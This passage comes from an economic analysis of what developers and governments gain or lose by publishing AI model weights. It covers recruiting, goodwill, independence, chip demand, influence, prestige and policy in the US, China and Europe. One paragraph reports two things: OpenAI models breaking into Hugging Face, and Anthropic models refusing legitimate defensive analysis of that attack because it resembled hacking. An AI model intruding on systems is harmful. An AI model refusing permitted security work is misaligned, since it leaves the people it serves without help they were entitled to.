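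Jamison and Yu say that later returns still outweigh immediate ones for Qwen, but their coefficients seem to imply the opposite. If ν is the same for every owner, an adopter is worth 0.62 units now and about 0.2 later. Alibaba's reasons for openness may therefore be more commercial and short-term than the study's general conclusion suggests, which would fit its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

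These comparisons depend heavily on using derivatives to measure adoption. *hf derivatives monthly*, a public dataset, lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen, 38,818 under Meta's name, 13,554 for Mistral and 7,439 for DeepSeek. About 70% of Qwen's are adapters, small sets of extra weights that people attach to a model without changing the original. Qwen has 3.5 times as many derivatives as Meta overall, but only 1.4 times as many that the dataset classes as fine-tuned models. Google, which Jamison and Yu leave out, has more fine-tuned models than either.

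DeepSeek has about an eighteenth as many derivatives as Qwen, so it looks unimportant by this measure. Yet Lambert and Brand found that it had up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025. People mostly use DeepSeek's large models as they are, and few have the hardware to fine-tune them. A study that measured adoption in tokens would have ranked DeepSeek first for part of the period and might have found a clearer return for DeepSeek. Derivatives work better for comparing countries than for comparing developers, since Lambert and Brand found the same shift towards Chinese models in derivatives, downloads and tokens.

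Repeating the study with newer data would raise a further problem, because one AI agent could upload fifty adapters overnight without representing fifty potential customers. By September, software that identified itself as an AI agent was creating about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

### From the estimates to a payment

Current revenue from hosting and support is probably a poor guide to what a company would ask for to stop releasing weights, because many owners in the study have been more open than that revenue would justify. A buyer should ask what the company expects from its next two or three models, and how much of that depends on releasing the current one. Alibaba may be an exception, since its sales records could show much of what it gains from openness.

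The study can't provide an estimate of the minimum acceptable payment, even in its own units. That payment also depends on what the company would earn without a release, and every model in the sample has public weights. Estimating those earnings would mean applying the equations far outside the range of the data.

They are better suited to an agreement that restricts a release without preventing it. Replacing a permissive licence with a non-commercial one lowers the openness score by 0.167. For a model of median quality with 23 adopters a month, the adoption equation predicts a fall to about 12. If Alibaba's records showed that each adopter brought in $1,000 of cloud profit, the Qwen estimates imply that each adopter's contribution to later models would be worth about another $330. Losing 11 adopters a month would then cost Alibaba about $15,000 a month, or $22,000 in total if interest in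 the model lasted six weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. If they were all like this one, restricting them all would cost it about $10 million.

The same calculation fails for the strongest models, which buyers are most likely to care about. At the highest quality in the sample, the equation predicts that a non-commercial licence would raise the odds of adoption by about 43%. This implausibly implies that Alibaba would benefit from the restriction.

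One reliable dollar figure for the value of an adopter would be enough to convert all the study's estimates into dollars, because the cost and the returns scale together. Any errors in those estimates would carry over into the dollar amounts. A better estimate would need to include closed models and their revenue, use a measure of adoption that gives more weight to a bank than to a student's experiment, and measure the cost of openness directly.

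Moonshot may already have data on that cost. It was the only seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days, and its accounts should show how much business it lost when that period ended. But twelve days is short, and some customers may have waited because they knew the weights were coming. If Moonshot varied the delay from model to model before publishing the weights, for example between two weeks and three months, it could separate the effect of publishing from the usual decline in interest after a launch.

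## Recruiting, reputation and developer goodwill

Jamison and Yu's equations leave out two possible gains that don't depend on how many outsiders build on a model. Publishing weights may help a developer hire researchers, and it may earn the developer a reputation that later helps it with customers and politicians. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that people want to work on open systems that many others will adopt, which "helps us recruit the best people".

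### The team as the lasting advantage

In July 2024 a Chinese interviewer asked Liang Wenfeng how DeepSeek could protect itself when it had just published a new design that made its V2 model much cheaper to run and that any rival could copy. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang answers that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when technology changes this fast, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He sees the lasting advantage in DeepSeek's team, which learns and improves with each project. He says DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, and researchers feel a sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He calls open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and says it earns the company respect and attracts people to it.

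The point about the team is sound, because a rival that downloads V2 can run it but needs capable people of its own to design something better. The claim that publishing costs nothing was roughly true in 2024, when DeepSeek sold very little. It is much less true now, although Liang told investors in 2026 that he still meant to publish.

Openness was only one of DeepSeek's attractions. When the interviewer asked how such a quiet company stayed the first choice of people who work on language models, Liang said it was because DeepSeek worked on the hardest problems. Staff could also use its chips without asking for approval. Most of the staff were new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, or people a few years out of university. They have few other ways to show what they can do, so the right to publish is probably worth more to them than to someone with an established name.

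Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian research teams for Hugging Face until recently, gives a similar account in Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*. Engineers at large companies often work on projects nobody outside has heard of, while anyone can look up who contributed to DeepSeek's models. Wang says some Chinese companies paid very well and still could not hire the best people, who wanted their names on papers. Some companies that kept their best models closed released something else to please their researchers, as a kind of "company perk". Wang's job was to promote open models, so he may overstate the effect, but he acted on the same preference himself when he left Google after it moved him to a project that was not open source.

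Public credit also helps researchers leave. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used a leading AI conference's acceptance decisions to estimate how publishing affects careers, and found that one paper raised its author's chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points. Meta's first Llama paper named 14 authors, and 11 of them had left the company by May 2025, according to Johnivan (2025) in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* Two of the model's developers later helped found Mistral. An employer that publishes may therefore lose some of its recruiting gains when researchers leave.

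### What researchers give up in pay

Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated what the right to publish is worth to scientists by comparing the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received. Offers that allowed publishing paid roughly 20% to 25% less than other offers to the same person, and the discount remained when Stern left out university jobs. The result depended on comparing each person's offers with one another, which rules out differences in ability as an explanation. Comparing pay between companies can hide the discount, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

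People vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would refuse to give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. They also wanted higher pay than others when the job did allow publishing, so an open company still has to pay a lot for them.

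The discount may not last, either. In *The Price of Silence*, a related study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach point out that some people accept lower pay because publications will help them earn more later. They will ask for a raise in a few years or take another job.

The evidence from AI is less direct. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed compared 200 million American job advertisements with 1.1 million publications. Companies trying to recruit AI staff published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. This suggests that companies use papers to attract people, but it doesn't show how much they save on pay.

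Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records. Those who left universities for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year, and their pay rose by 63% relative to similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Not all of the extra pay is compensation for publishing less, because companies had other reasons to pay well and universities often could not match their offers. Still, many researchers evidently accept publishing less when the pay is high enough.

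Stern's percentage probably does not apply to the best-paid people in AI. A biologist might give up $25,000 of a $100,000 salary to publish, but few AI researchers would give up $2.5 million of a $10 million package for the same right.

### Hiring at closed laboratories and at Meta

Anthropic has been more successful at hiring than almost anyone without publishing the weights of its best models, which suggests that researchers don't care a great deal about openness. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports the venture capital firm SignalFire's analysis of people whom the main laboratories hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, Anthropic had kept 80% of its hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Meta had the lowest rate even though it was the only one of the four that published its best models' weights. Anthropic also refused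 to match the highest salaries that Meta was offering.

A second measure, the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves, seems to favour Anthropic even more, but it mostly reflects growth. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data from the analysis company Zeki on research and advanced-engineering staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. If two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year, but one grows by 20% and the other by 150%, the first hires three people for each departure and the second hires sixteen. Among large technology companies, Meta looked good, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

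In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to regain a leading position in AI by offering researchers very high pay. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, quotes the investor Deedy Das, who had heard of offers starting at $2 million a year and others above $10 million. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Meta hired some of the researchers it wanted, including four from OpenAI (Gurman and Wagner, 2025), but several others turned it down for OpenAI or Anthropic.

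Goldman's sources blamed recent layoffs and doubts about whether Meta could still build leading models. "Aura is not for sale," said Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta. Later that year Meta laid off 600 AI staff, some of whom it had only just hired (Hemmadi, 2025). Meta had these problems even though it was famous for publishing its models, so openness clearly can't make up for weak models or an unstable workplace. It may still have helped, since Meta might have had to pay even more if it had kept its models closed.

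DeepMind, by contrast, became more secretive. By April 2025 it had introduced stricter reviews of papers and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. In mid-2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about 2. Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have contributed to the fall. But Google was also shifting the laboratory's focus to products, and rivals were offering cash and shares that might soon be very valuable. Of the people who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which releases the weights of its best models, so freedom to publish was probably not their main reason for leaving.

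### Pricing the hiring gain

The yearly gain has three parts:

hiring gain ≈ (pay forgone × researchers) + (months saved × value of a month × hires) + (departures avoided × cost of replacement)

Suppose an invented developer employs 200 researchers, and a completely closed employer would have to pay each of them $1 million a year.

| Part of the gain | Assumption | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay | Researchers accept 5% less in order to publish | $10 million |
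| Faster hiring | 50 recruits start a month sooner, each adding $60,000 more than a month's pay | $3 million |
| Lower turnover | 9% of researchers leave each year instead of 12%, and each replacement costs $500,000 | $3 million |

The total is $16 million a year. The 9% is about what SignalFire (2026) found for engineers at large technology companies. The 5% discount is a guess, set well below Stern's estimate because so many people will give up publishing for little extra pay. The total would be $56 million with a 25% discount and $6 million with none.

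All three figures have to assume the same pay policy. If the developer cut its offers until they were no more attractive than a closed rival's, it would save more on pay but no longer hire faster or keep people longer. Adding the largest possible pay saving to the largest possible hiring effect would count the developer's extra appeal twice.

Much of the $16 million might not depend on publishing weights. Stern, Sauermann and Roach, and Ahmed all studied papers, and a company can credit researchers by name in a paper while keeping the weights private. Ahmed also found that companies tend to publish their less commercially valuable papers, so they can attract recruits without giving away their best ideas. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23. In that period it described its largest language models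 in papers but did not release their weights.

Publishing weights probably adds something beyond papers, because other people can check the results and build on the model. If papers alone would preserve three-quarters of the $16 million annual gain in the example, publishing weights as well is worth the other $4 million. If the developer could also release small models, as the Chinese companies did to please their researchers, a ban on frontier weights might cost it only $2 million a year in hiring. An agreement that banned papers too would cost it the full $16 million.

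These averages could miss the people who matter most. Industry insiders told Goldman that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide are qualified to build the most advanced language models. If open weights persuaded two of them to accept $8 million a year instead of $10 million, the developer would save $4 million, as much as open weights add across all 200 researchers in the example. If a few such people refused to work for a closed developer at any salary, the loss could be much greater than any figure in the table.

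A developer could replace the guesses by using the question in *The Price of Silence* to ask applicants the lowest salary they would accept for otherwise identical jobs with different publishing rights. One job would allow them to publish only papers, another papers and small models, and a third papers and all weights. Applicants should understand these distinctions, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a survey that asked machine learning researchers how openly people should share each of several aspects of research. But people can approve of sharing in a survey without giving up any salary. Real offers would be better evidence, and sought-after AI researchers often have several to compare, as Stern's biologists did.

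### Goodwill and how developers lose it

Goodwill is outsiders' willingness to favour a developer because of its past actions. Students who learn on a company's free model may later apply for a job there, and programmers may try its next model first. *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), which advises academics who can't compete with industry's budgets, says Meta "stands out" among companies that release their best models. Wang thinks researchers' use of Qwen now makes it easy for Alibaba to approach them about anything else.

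Goodwill can also bring political allies. A university or small company that relies on free weights has its own reasons to oppose restrictions on them, and legislators may trust it more than they trust Meta. But these allies mostly defend open weights in general, as the coalition behind the July 2026 letter did, so a developer would get much of that protection even if it released no weights itself.

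Goodwill fades unless the developer renews it. Suppose it brings a developer $20 million a year in extra profit, half of it disappears each year, and new releases restore that half. If the developer pauses releases for one year, its profit falls by $10 million in that year, $5 million in the next, and so on, for a total loss of about $20 million. If it stops releasing permanently, the annual loss grows to nearly $20 million. This is another reason a short pause should be cheaper to buy than a permanent ban.

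Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, shows how a release can reduce goodwill. AllMind, summarizing reporting by Business Insider, describes a "lukewarm reception" and delays to Behemoth, the largest model in the family, because of concerns about its performance. Meta had also advertised a high place on a popular ranking, but it had used a different version from the one it published, and the ranking's operators objected publicly. Llama's share of new derivatives was already falling, so it's hard to say how much harm this episode did. But developers moved to better models despite the admiration Meta had earned in 2023.

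Stricter licences seem to cause less resentment, at least when developers understand the reason for them. Wang says Moonshot limited commercial use of a Kimi model, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, then limited it further, because hosting companies were making money from models that others had paid to train. Wang treats these terms as experiments and expects a standard compromise within a year or two. People who already have the older weights also lose nothing under a new licence.

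Breaking a promise would probably be worse. Liang said in the 2024 interview, "We will not change to closed source." If DeepSeek took private money to stop publishing and the deal became known, many developers would feel betrayed. If a law or treaty forced it to stop, they would mostly blame the governments. DeepSeek might therefore accept less compensation for stopping under a public rule than in a private deal.

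Goodwill has financial value only when it changes someone's decision, for example if an applicant accepts a lower salary or a company buys access from the developer instead of a cheaper host. Admirers who only download the model bring in nothing. According to Wang, Moonshot used to spend tens of millions of yuan a year advertising Kimi, but the people it attracted soon left, and the company found that high scores for an open model were better publicity. If Moonshot saved 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year this way, only the extra amount it would have needed to spend advertising a closed model with the same scores counts as a gain from openness.

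Most of these benefits already appear elsewhere in an estimate, as cheaper hires or extra sales, so adding a separate sum for goodwill would count them twice. Political support is the main exception. A developer could value it by multiplying the cost of a proposed restriction by how much its own releases lower the chance of the restriction passing. If a rule would cost the developer $200 million and its releases make the rule two percentage points less likely, the support is worth $4 million.

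## What states gain: independence, industry, influence and prestige

A government may want a model released even if the developer would lose money. The country can gain a supply of AI that no foreign company can cut off, more business for its chipmakers, and influence and prestige abroad. Hardly any of these gains appear in the developer's accounts, so an estimate has to start from what governments pay for similar things, or from what they would lose without them.

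### Independence from foreign suppliers

A country that rents its AI from abroad depends on the seller and on the seller's government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). Lawfare reports that both models were available again on July 1. Few foreign customers can have built much on them before the order, so it probably did little direct harm. The same order against a model that a country's hospitals and tax offices had used for a year would be much more serious.

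A closed model may also refuse work that its user urgently needs. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked two Anthropic models to help analyze the attack, but the models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The staff then switched to a version of Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the episode to argue that closed models' safeguards carry their own security risks.

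Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe how Chinese legal scholars see the risks of closed models. With a foreign closed model, data leaves the country, nobody at home can inspect the system, and the owner can end the service at any time. A domestic closed model keeps the data at home and allows oversight, but its owner could still end the service. If they have the weights, ministries, banks and armed forces can run a model offline and train it on classified data.

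A private copy of the weights would be enough for this, as it would for Mistral's customers, and a government could buy one from a domestic developer or require one as a condition of public contracts. Publication cheaply gives thousands of local companies the same protection, but China and the United States could get much of what they want for their own agencies without it. Countries with no frontier developer gain far more, and they gain it from other countries' releases. Singapore's national AI program, for example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's independence is a gain for China only to the extent that it brings China goodwill or business.

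A country that can protect itself in two ways should value the protection at the cheaper one:

yearly value of independence ≈ the smaller of (cost of an equivalent domestic model) and (chance of losing access × loss if that happens)

Suppose a country has a 5% chance each year of losing access to the foreign models it uses, and would need four months to find a replacement, at a cost to its economy of $1 billion a month. The expected loss is $200 million a year. Full independence is worth the smaller of that loss and the yearly cost of training and updating a domestic model, so it is worth $150 million if the model would cost $150 million and $200 million if it would cost $2 billion. A foreign open model that shortened the search for a replacement to one month would save the country $150 million a year, whoever published it.

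An agreement to stop future releases would remove this protection only gradually, because everyone could keep running the weights already published. The loss would grow as those models fell behind. Published weights also don't make a state independent of imported chips. A European ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers probably still needs Nvidia's chips.

### Demand for domestic chips and clouds

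DeepSeek released its V4 models on April 24, 2026, after working closely with Huawei to make them run on Huawei's Ascend processors. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reports that shares in SMIC, which manufactures the Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong trading. Shares in two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas (Zhipu's name on the stock exchange), fell by more than 9%. A government that counts SMIC's gain has to subtract these losses. Investors were also reacting to a strong model that ran on Huawei chips, so a V4 with closed weights might have moved the shares just as much.

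Publishing a model's weights helps domestic chipmakers because they can tune their products to the model without asking its developer. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run code on its chips. This advantage shrinks as popular models come to run well on other chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. He has an interest in this argument, since it supports letting Nvidia sell more chips in China.

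DeepSeek has been willing to spend money to support Chinese hardware. According to investor minutes that ChinaTalk analyzed, Huawei allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said DeepSeek was buying them mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, since it could get "some noncompliant chips" elsewhere. He also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, so the 16,000 would do the work of about 4,000 Nvidia chips. If a Huawei chip cost $10,000 and an Nvidia chip $30,000, DeepSeek would be spending $160 million on computing power that would cost $120 million from Nvidia, if it could find enough Nvidia chips. The extra $40 million would be a contribution to Chinese industry, but DeepSeek could have made the same contribution with closed weights.

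Foreign use of Chinese open models may help American chipmakers more than Huawei, at least for now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese developers don't have enough chips to serve the whole world while training their next models. Open weights let foreign users supply the computing power themselves, mostly with Nvidia chips. Nvidia and AMD have already adapted many Chinese models to their hardware. Huawei's production is also limited, so extra demand may only lengthen waiting times. But its position is improving. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

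Cloud companies may benefit sooner. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen might send more business to China's cloud services.

We can estimate the value of the gain from what the state already pays for the same result. Suppose publishing a model raises domestic chip sales by $500 million a year, and the government already subsidizes chipmakers at 20 cents for each extra dollar of sales. It evidently values an extra dollar of sales at 20 cents or more, so the release is worth at least $100 million a year to it. The full $500 million would be far too high an estimate, because the engineers and factories would otherwise have produced something else. The hard part is estimating the $500 million, which should include only sales that depend on publication.

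### Influence through adoption and technical standards

Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in 2025. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, but with access to models instead of loans.

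Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries using Chinese open models will also come to accept China's technical standards and rules. He thinks using the models will persuade them better than exporting the rules alone would. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* makes a similar argument, saying open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

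Wide use alone doesn't make a model a standard. People have to follow a standard for their products to work with everyone else's, and the difficulty of switching keeps them on it even when something better comes along. Llama was once the basis for most open models, yet developers moved to Qwen within about two years. The closest thing to a standard in this market is probably the request format of OpenAI's closed API, which DeepSeek and many other companies accept. China's models have very large numbers of users, but there is little sign so far that those users would find it hard to leave.

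Models might also spread political views. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, and under the American plan officials are to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But people can train this out of an open model, as Perplexity, an American search company, did with R1 in early 2025, publishing the result. Most users won't do this, so the original answers could still reach many people, though probably few of them use a coding model to learn about Chinese politics.

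Independence and influence also work against each other. Many foreigners choose open weights because nobody can take them away, so China can threaten them with little beyond withholding the next model. In October 2026, after Beijing proposed new export controls, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that China was letting the releases continue while making clear that it could stop them. A government that mainly wants power over other countries would do better to sell them a service. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes American plans to export hardware, models, software and standards together, on the grounds that they would tie allies to systems they can't easily leave.

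China's spending on influence elsewhere gives a rough benchmark. It has paid about $6 billion into the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which gives it more than a quarter of the votes. If China could earn two percentage points more on this money elsewhere, its position in the bank costs it about $120 million a year. Publishing a model brings no votes, and China could keep some of the influence by selling cheap access to a closed model instead. If an open model family brought a quarter as much influence as the bank, and cheap access alone would preserve half of that, the influence added by publishing would be worth about $15 million a year.

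Both fractions are guesses. A researcher could improve on them by checking whether countries that adopted Qwen early went on to buy more Chinese cloud services, or support more Chinese proposals in international standards bodies, than similar countries that adopted it late. Countries already friendly to China may have adopted it sooner, so the comparison would have to measure changes from each country's behavior before adoption.

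### Prestige

R1 showed that China was not as far behind in AI as most of the world had thought, and Webster suspects that many Chinese officials were surprised too. A closed R1 would have earned China much of the same respect, since outsiders could have tested it through an API. Releasing the weights made the achievement easier to check and made China look generous while American companies were keeping even their older models private.

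Governments also spend a lot on other national symbols, such as the Olympics. Before London hosted the 2012 Games, Atkinson and colleagues (2008), in *Are We Willing to Pay Enough to "Back the Bid"?*, asked residents of London, Manchester and Glasgow how much extra tax they would pay to have them. Scaled up to the whole country, the answers came to about £2 billion. The government later set a public budget of £9.3 billion, but this also paid for rebuilding part of east London, so it overstates what the prestige was worth. The survey figure is a better guide, although people can overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it.

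Nobody seems to have asked the same question about AI models. An open model gives most people much less to enjoy than the Olympics do, so its prestige may be worth only a small fraction as much to them. At 1% of the British figure, it would be worth £20 million. Researchers could describe two versions of the same national model to survey respondents, one open and one closed, and ask how much more they would pay for the open one. Officials may value prestige more highly than the public does, and their view matters most in a negotiation.

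Prestige depends on rank, so it falls when others catch up, and a country's tenth impressive release probably adds very little to it. R1 had little competition among open reasoning models in January 2025. Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu had all published strong models in the same year as V4 before it came out, and Gordon expected V4 to affect markets less than its predecessor had.

Suppose being the only country with a frontier open model is worth $300 million a year in prestige, being one of two is worth $100 million, and having none while a rival has one is worth −$50 million. If both countries now publish, a country that stopped on its own would lose $150 million a year, while each would lose $100 million if both stopped. Compensating each country for lost prestige would therefore take less money under a general agreement than under a separate one. A buyer could also offer prestige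 in place of some of the money, for instance by letting the country host the body that supervises the agreement.

### American policy and the industry letter

The Action Plan, published in July 2025, supports open models because startups can use them without depending on one supplier, companies and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics need the weights for their experiments. It calls for the leading open models to be American and "founded on American values". But it lets each developer decide whether to release its models, and its recommendations are modest, such as easier access to computing power and more help for small businesses adopting open models. Some officials thought China was already benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

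A year later, in an open letter dated July 24, 2026, technology companies argued that open weights increase competition, lower costs, and give customers more control over their data and systems. They admitted that developers can't recall a model once it is released, but said that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. They also defended distillation and asked the government to expand access to computing power, pay for shared training materials, and avoid "premature restrictions".

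Most of the signatories stand to gain from these policies. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that open models run on. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first 25 names. OpenAI had joined by the time Xinhua published *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), which counted 32 signatories. The list in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names, including Google but still not Anthropic.

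The letter did not commit its signatories to publish anything, so it is weak evidence of what openness is worth, even to them. Its argument about national leadership is also incomplete, because American factories and hospitals can get lower costs and more control from Chinese open models, as many American companies already do. The national gain from American open weights is whatever they add to what Chinese models already provide, such as greater trust or protection in case the Chinese government stops the supply.

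Government policy since then has mostly not restricted open models. In August, three people familiar with the White House's voluntary framework for vetting advanced models said it would exempt those with open weights (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Later that month the White House published a 24-page national security technology strategy. Stan (2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*) found no mention of open weights in it, although its lists are described there as incomplete. Some people in Washington want to ban Chinese open models. Brookings opposes a ban, arguing that it would weaken competition and invite retaliation. In December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight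 AI models*).

This suggests that the American government sees some value in open models but has not yet been willing to give up much for them. An exemption from voluntary vetting costs the government no money, though it may weaken security.

### China's support and its limits

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support, because the next point in the speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently judged that releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was worth the risk.

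The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. At a court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed three levels of control. Companies would only have to register basic models, would need a security assessment to release frontier ones, and in principle could not release technology that bears on national security.

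On October 16 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would cover running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreign use through APIs, websites or apps. According to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, companies that export AI technology by open-sourcing it would get licences automatically, more or less as soon as they applied. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, days later, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

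DeepSeek has since added its own controls. Under a policy published on December 3, a model approved for its website and API needs separate approval before DeepSeek can publish the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) says DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. The comparison makes sense because publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download something equally capable.

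Automatic licences suggest that Beijing expects to gain from most releases. It may already expect to lose from releasing models that are very good at hacking. If so, a foreign government that paid China to keep such models closed might be paying for something Beijing intended to do anyway. Beijing might also ask for less to keep them closed now, while it is undecided, than after it has built a diplomatic program around free models.

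### Europe and the evidence from public budgets

European governments depend on foreign suppliers for both models and chips, so independence is the main part of their case for open models. Mistral has built much of its business on the demand for independence. The European Union's Digital Europe Programme is providing €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget of OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025 to build open models for European languages. The EU contribution is about €7 million a year, although the use of public supercomputers probably adds a good deal to the real cost.

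The best-known American example is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million towards fully open models for scientists. Peddie, in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*, says the project will last five years, so the public share averages $15 million a year. Ai2 (2025) announced the award on August 14, three weeks after the Action Plan came out. A grant of this size takes much longer than three weeks to arrange, so the plan can't have been the original reason for it.

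Budgets like these are a form of revealed preference. If officials spend $15 million a year on something, they presumably think it is worth at least that much. It could be worth far more to them, just as a family would pay far more than its water bill to avoid losing its water. Governments also get most open models for free. Washington doesn't need to pay for weights that Meta and Nvidia publish for their own reasons, and Beijing can support open models through cheap computing power and light regulation, which never appear in a budget for open models.

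The figures can also overstate the value of openness. The NSF money pays for researchers, training and new models, and the project would cost about the same if Ai2 kept the weights private. A budget shows what the whole project is worth to the government, and measuring what openness adds would require a comparison with a similar closed project. State investment in a company is even harder to interpret, because the Chinese state fund that invested in DeepSeek received shares it can sell later.

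A better test would use choices in which openness was the only difference. A ministry commissioning a new model could ask each bidder for two prices, one for a model licensed only for government use and one for the same model with published weights. If the ministry chose an open version at €30 million over a private one at €24 million, publication was worth at least €6 million to it. Several such contracts would give a useful range of estimates, although few would involve frontier models.

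### What release costs a state

Rivals and adversaries can download an open model too. The harm to the state depends on how far the model is ahead of what they already have. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's best models changes little, because few others have the computing power to use them on a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has it, has stronger models of its own. Zhipu profits from being allowed to publish, but the point about the United States seems right. The argument about computing power is less convincing for criminal groups, which may need much less of it to do serious damage.

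The United States has more to lose. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Suppose the US government valued each month of its lead over China at $1 billion. Publishing a model five months ahead would then cost it about $5 billion, compared with the $15 million a year it spends through NSF. Publishing a model no better than the best Chinese open one would cost it almost nothing in lost lead, which may be why officials are comfortable with American open models behind the frontier.

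Domestic companies may also sell less abroad. For China the loss is probably small, because many foreign customers would not have bought access anyway. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to publish its models to reach them.

American closed developers sell far more. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly $100 billion a year. If 40% of that came from abroad, and an open American model of equal quality took a tenth of those foreign sales, they would lose about $4 billion a year. The national loss would be smaller, since the companies could use some of the freed computing power and staff for other work. It would be smaller still if a Chinese open model was about to take the same customers.

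### Paying the state and paying the firm

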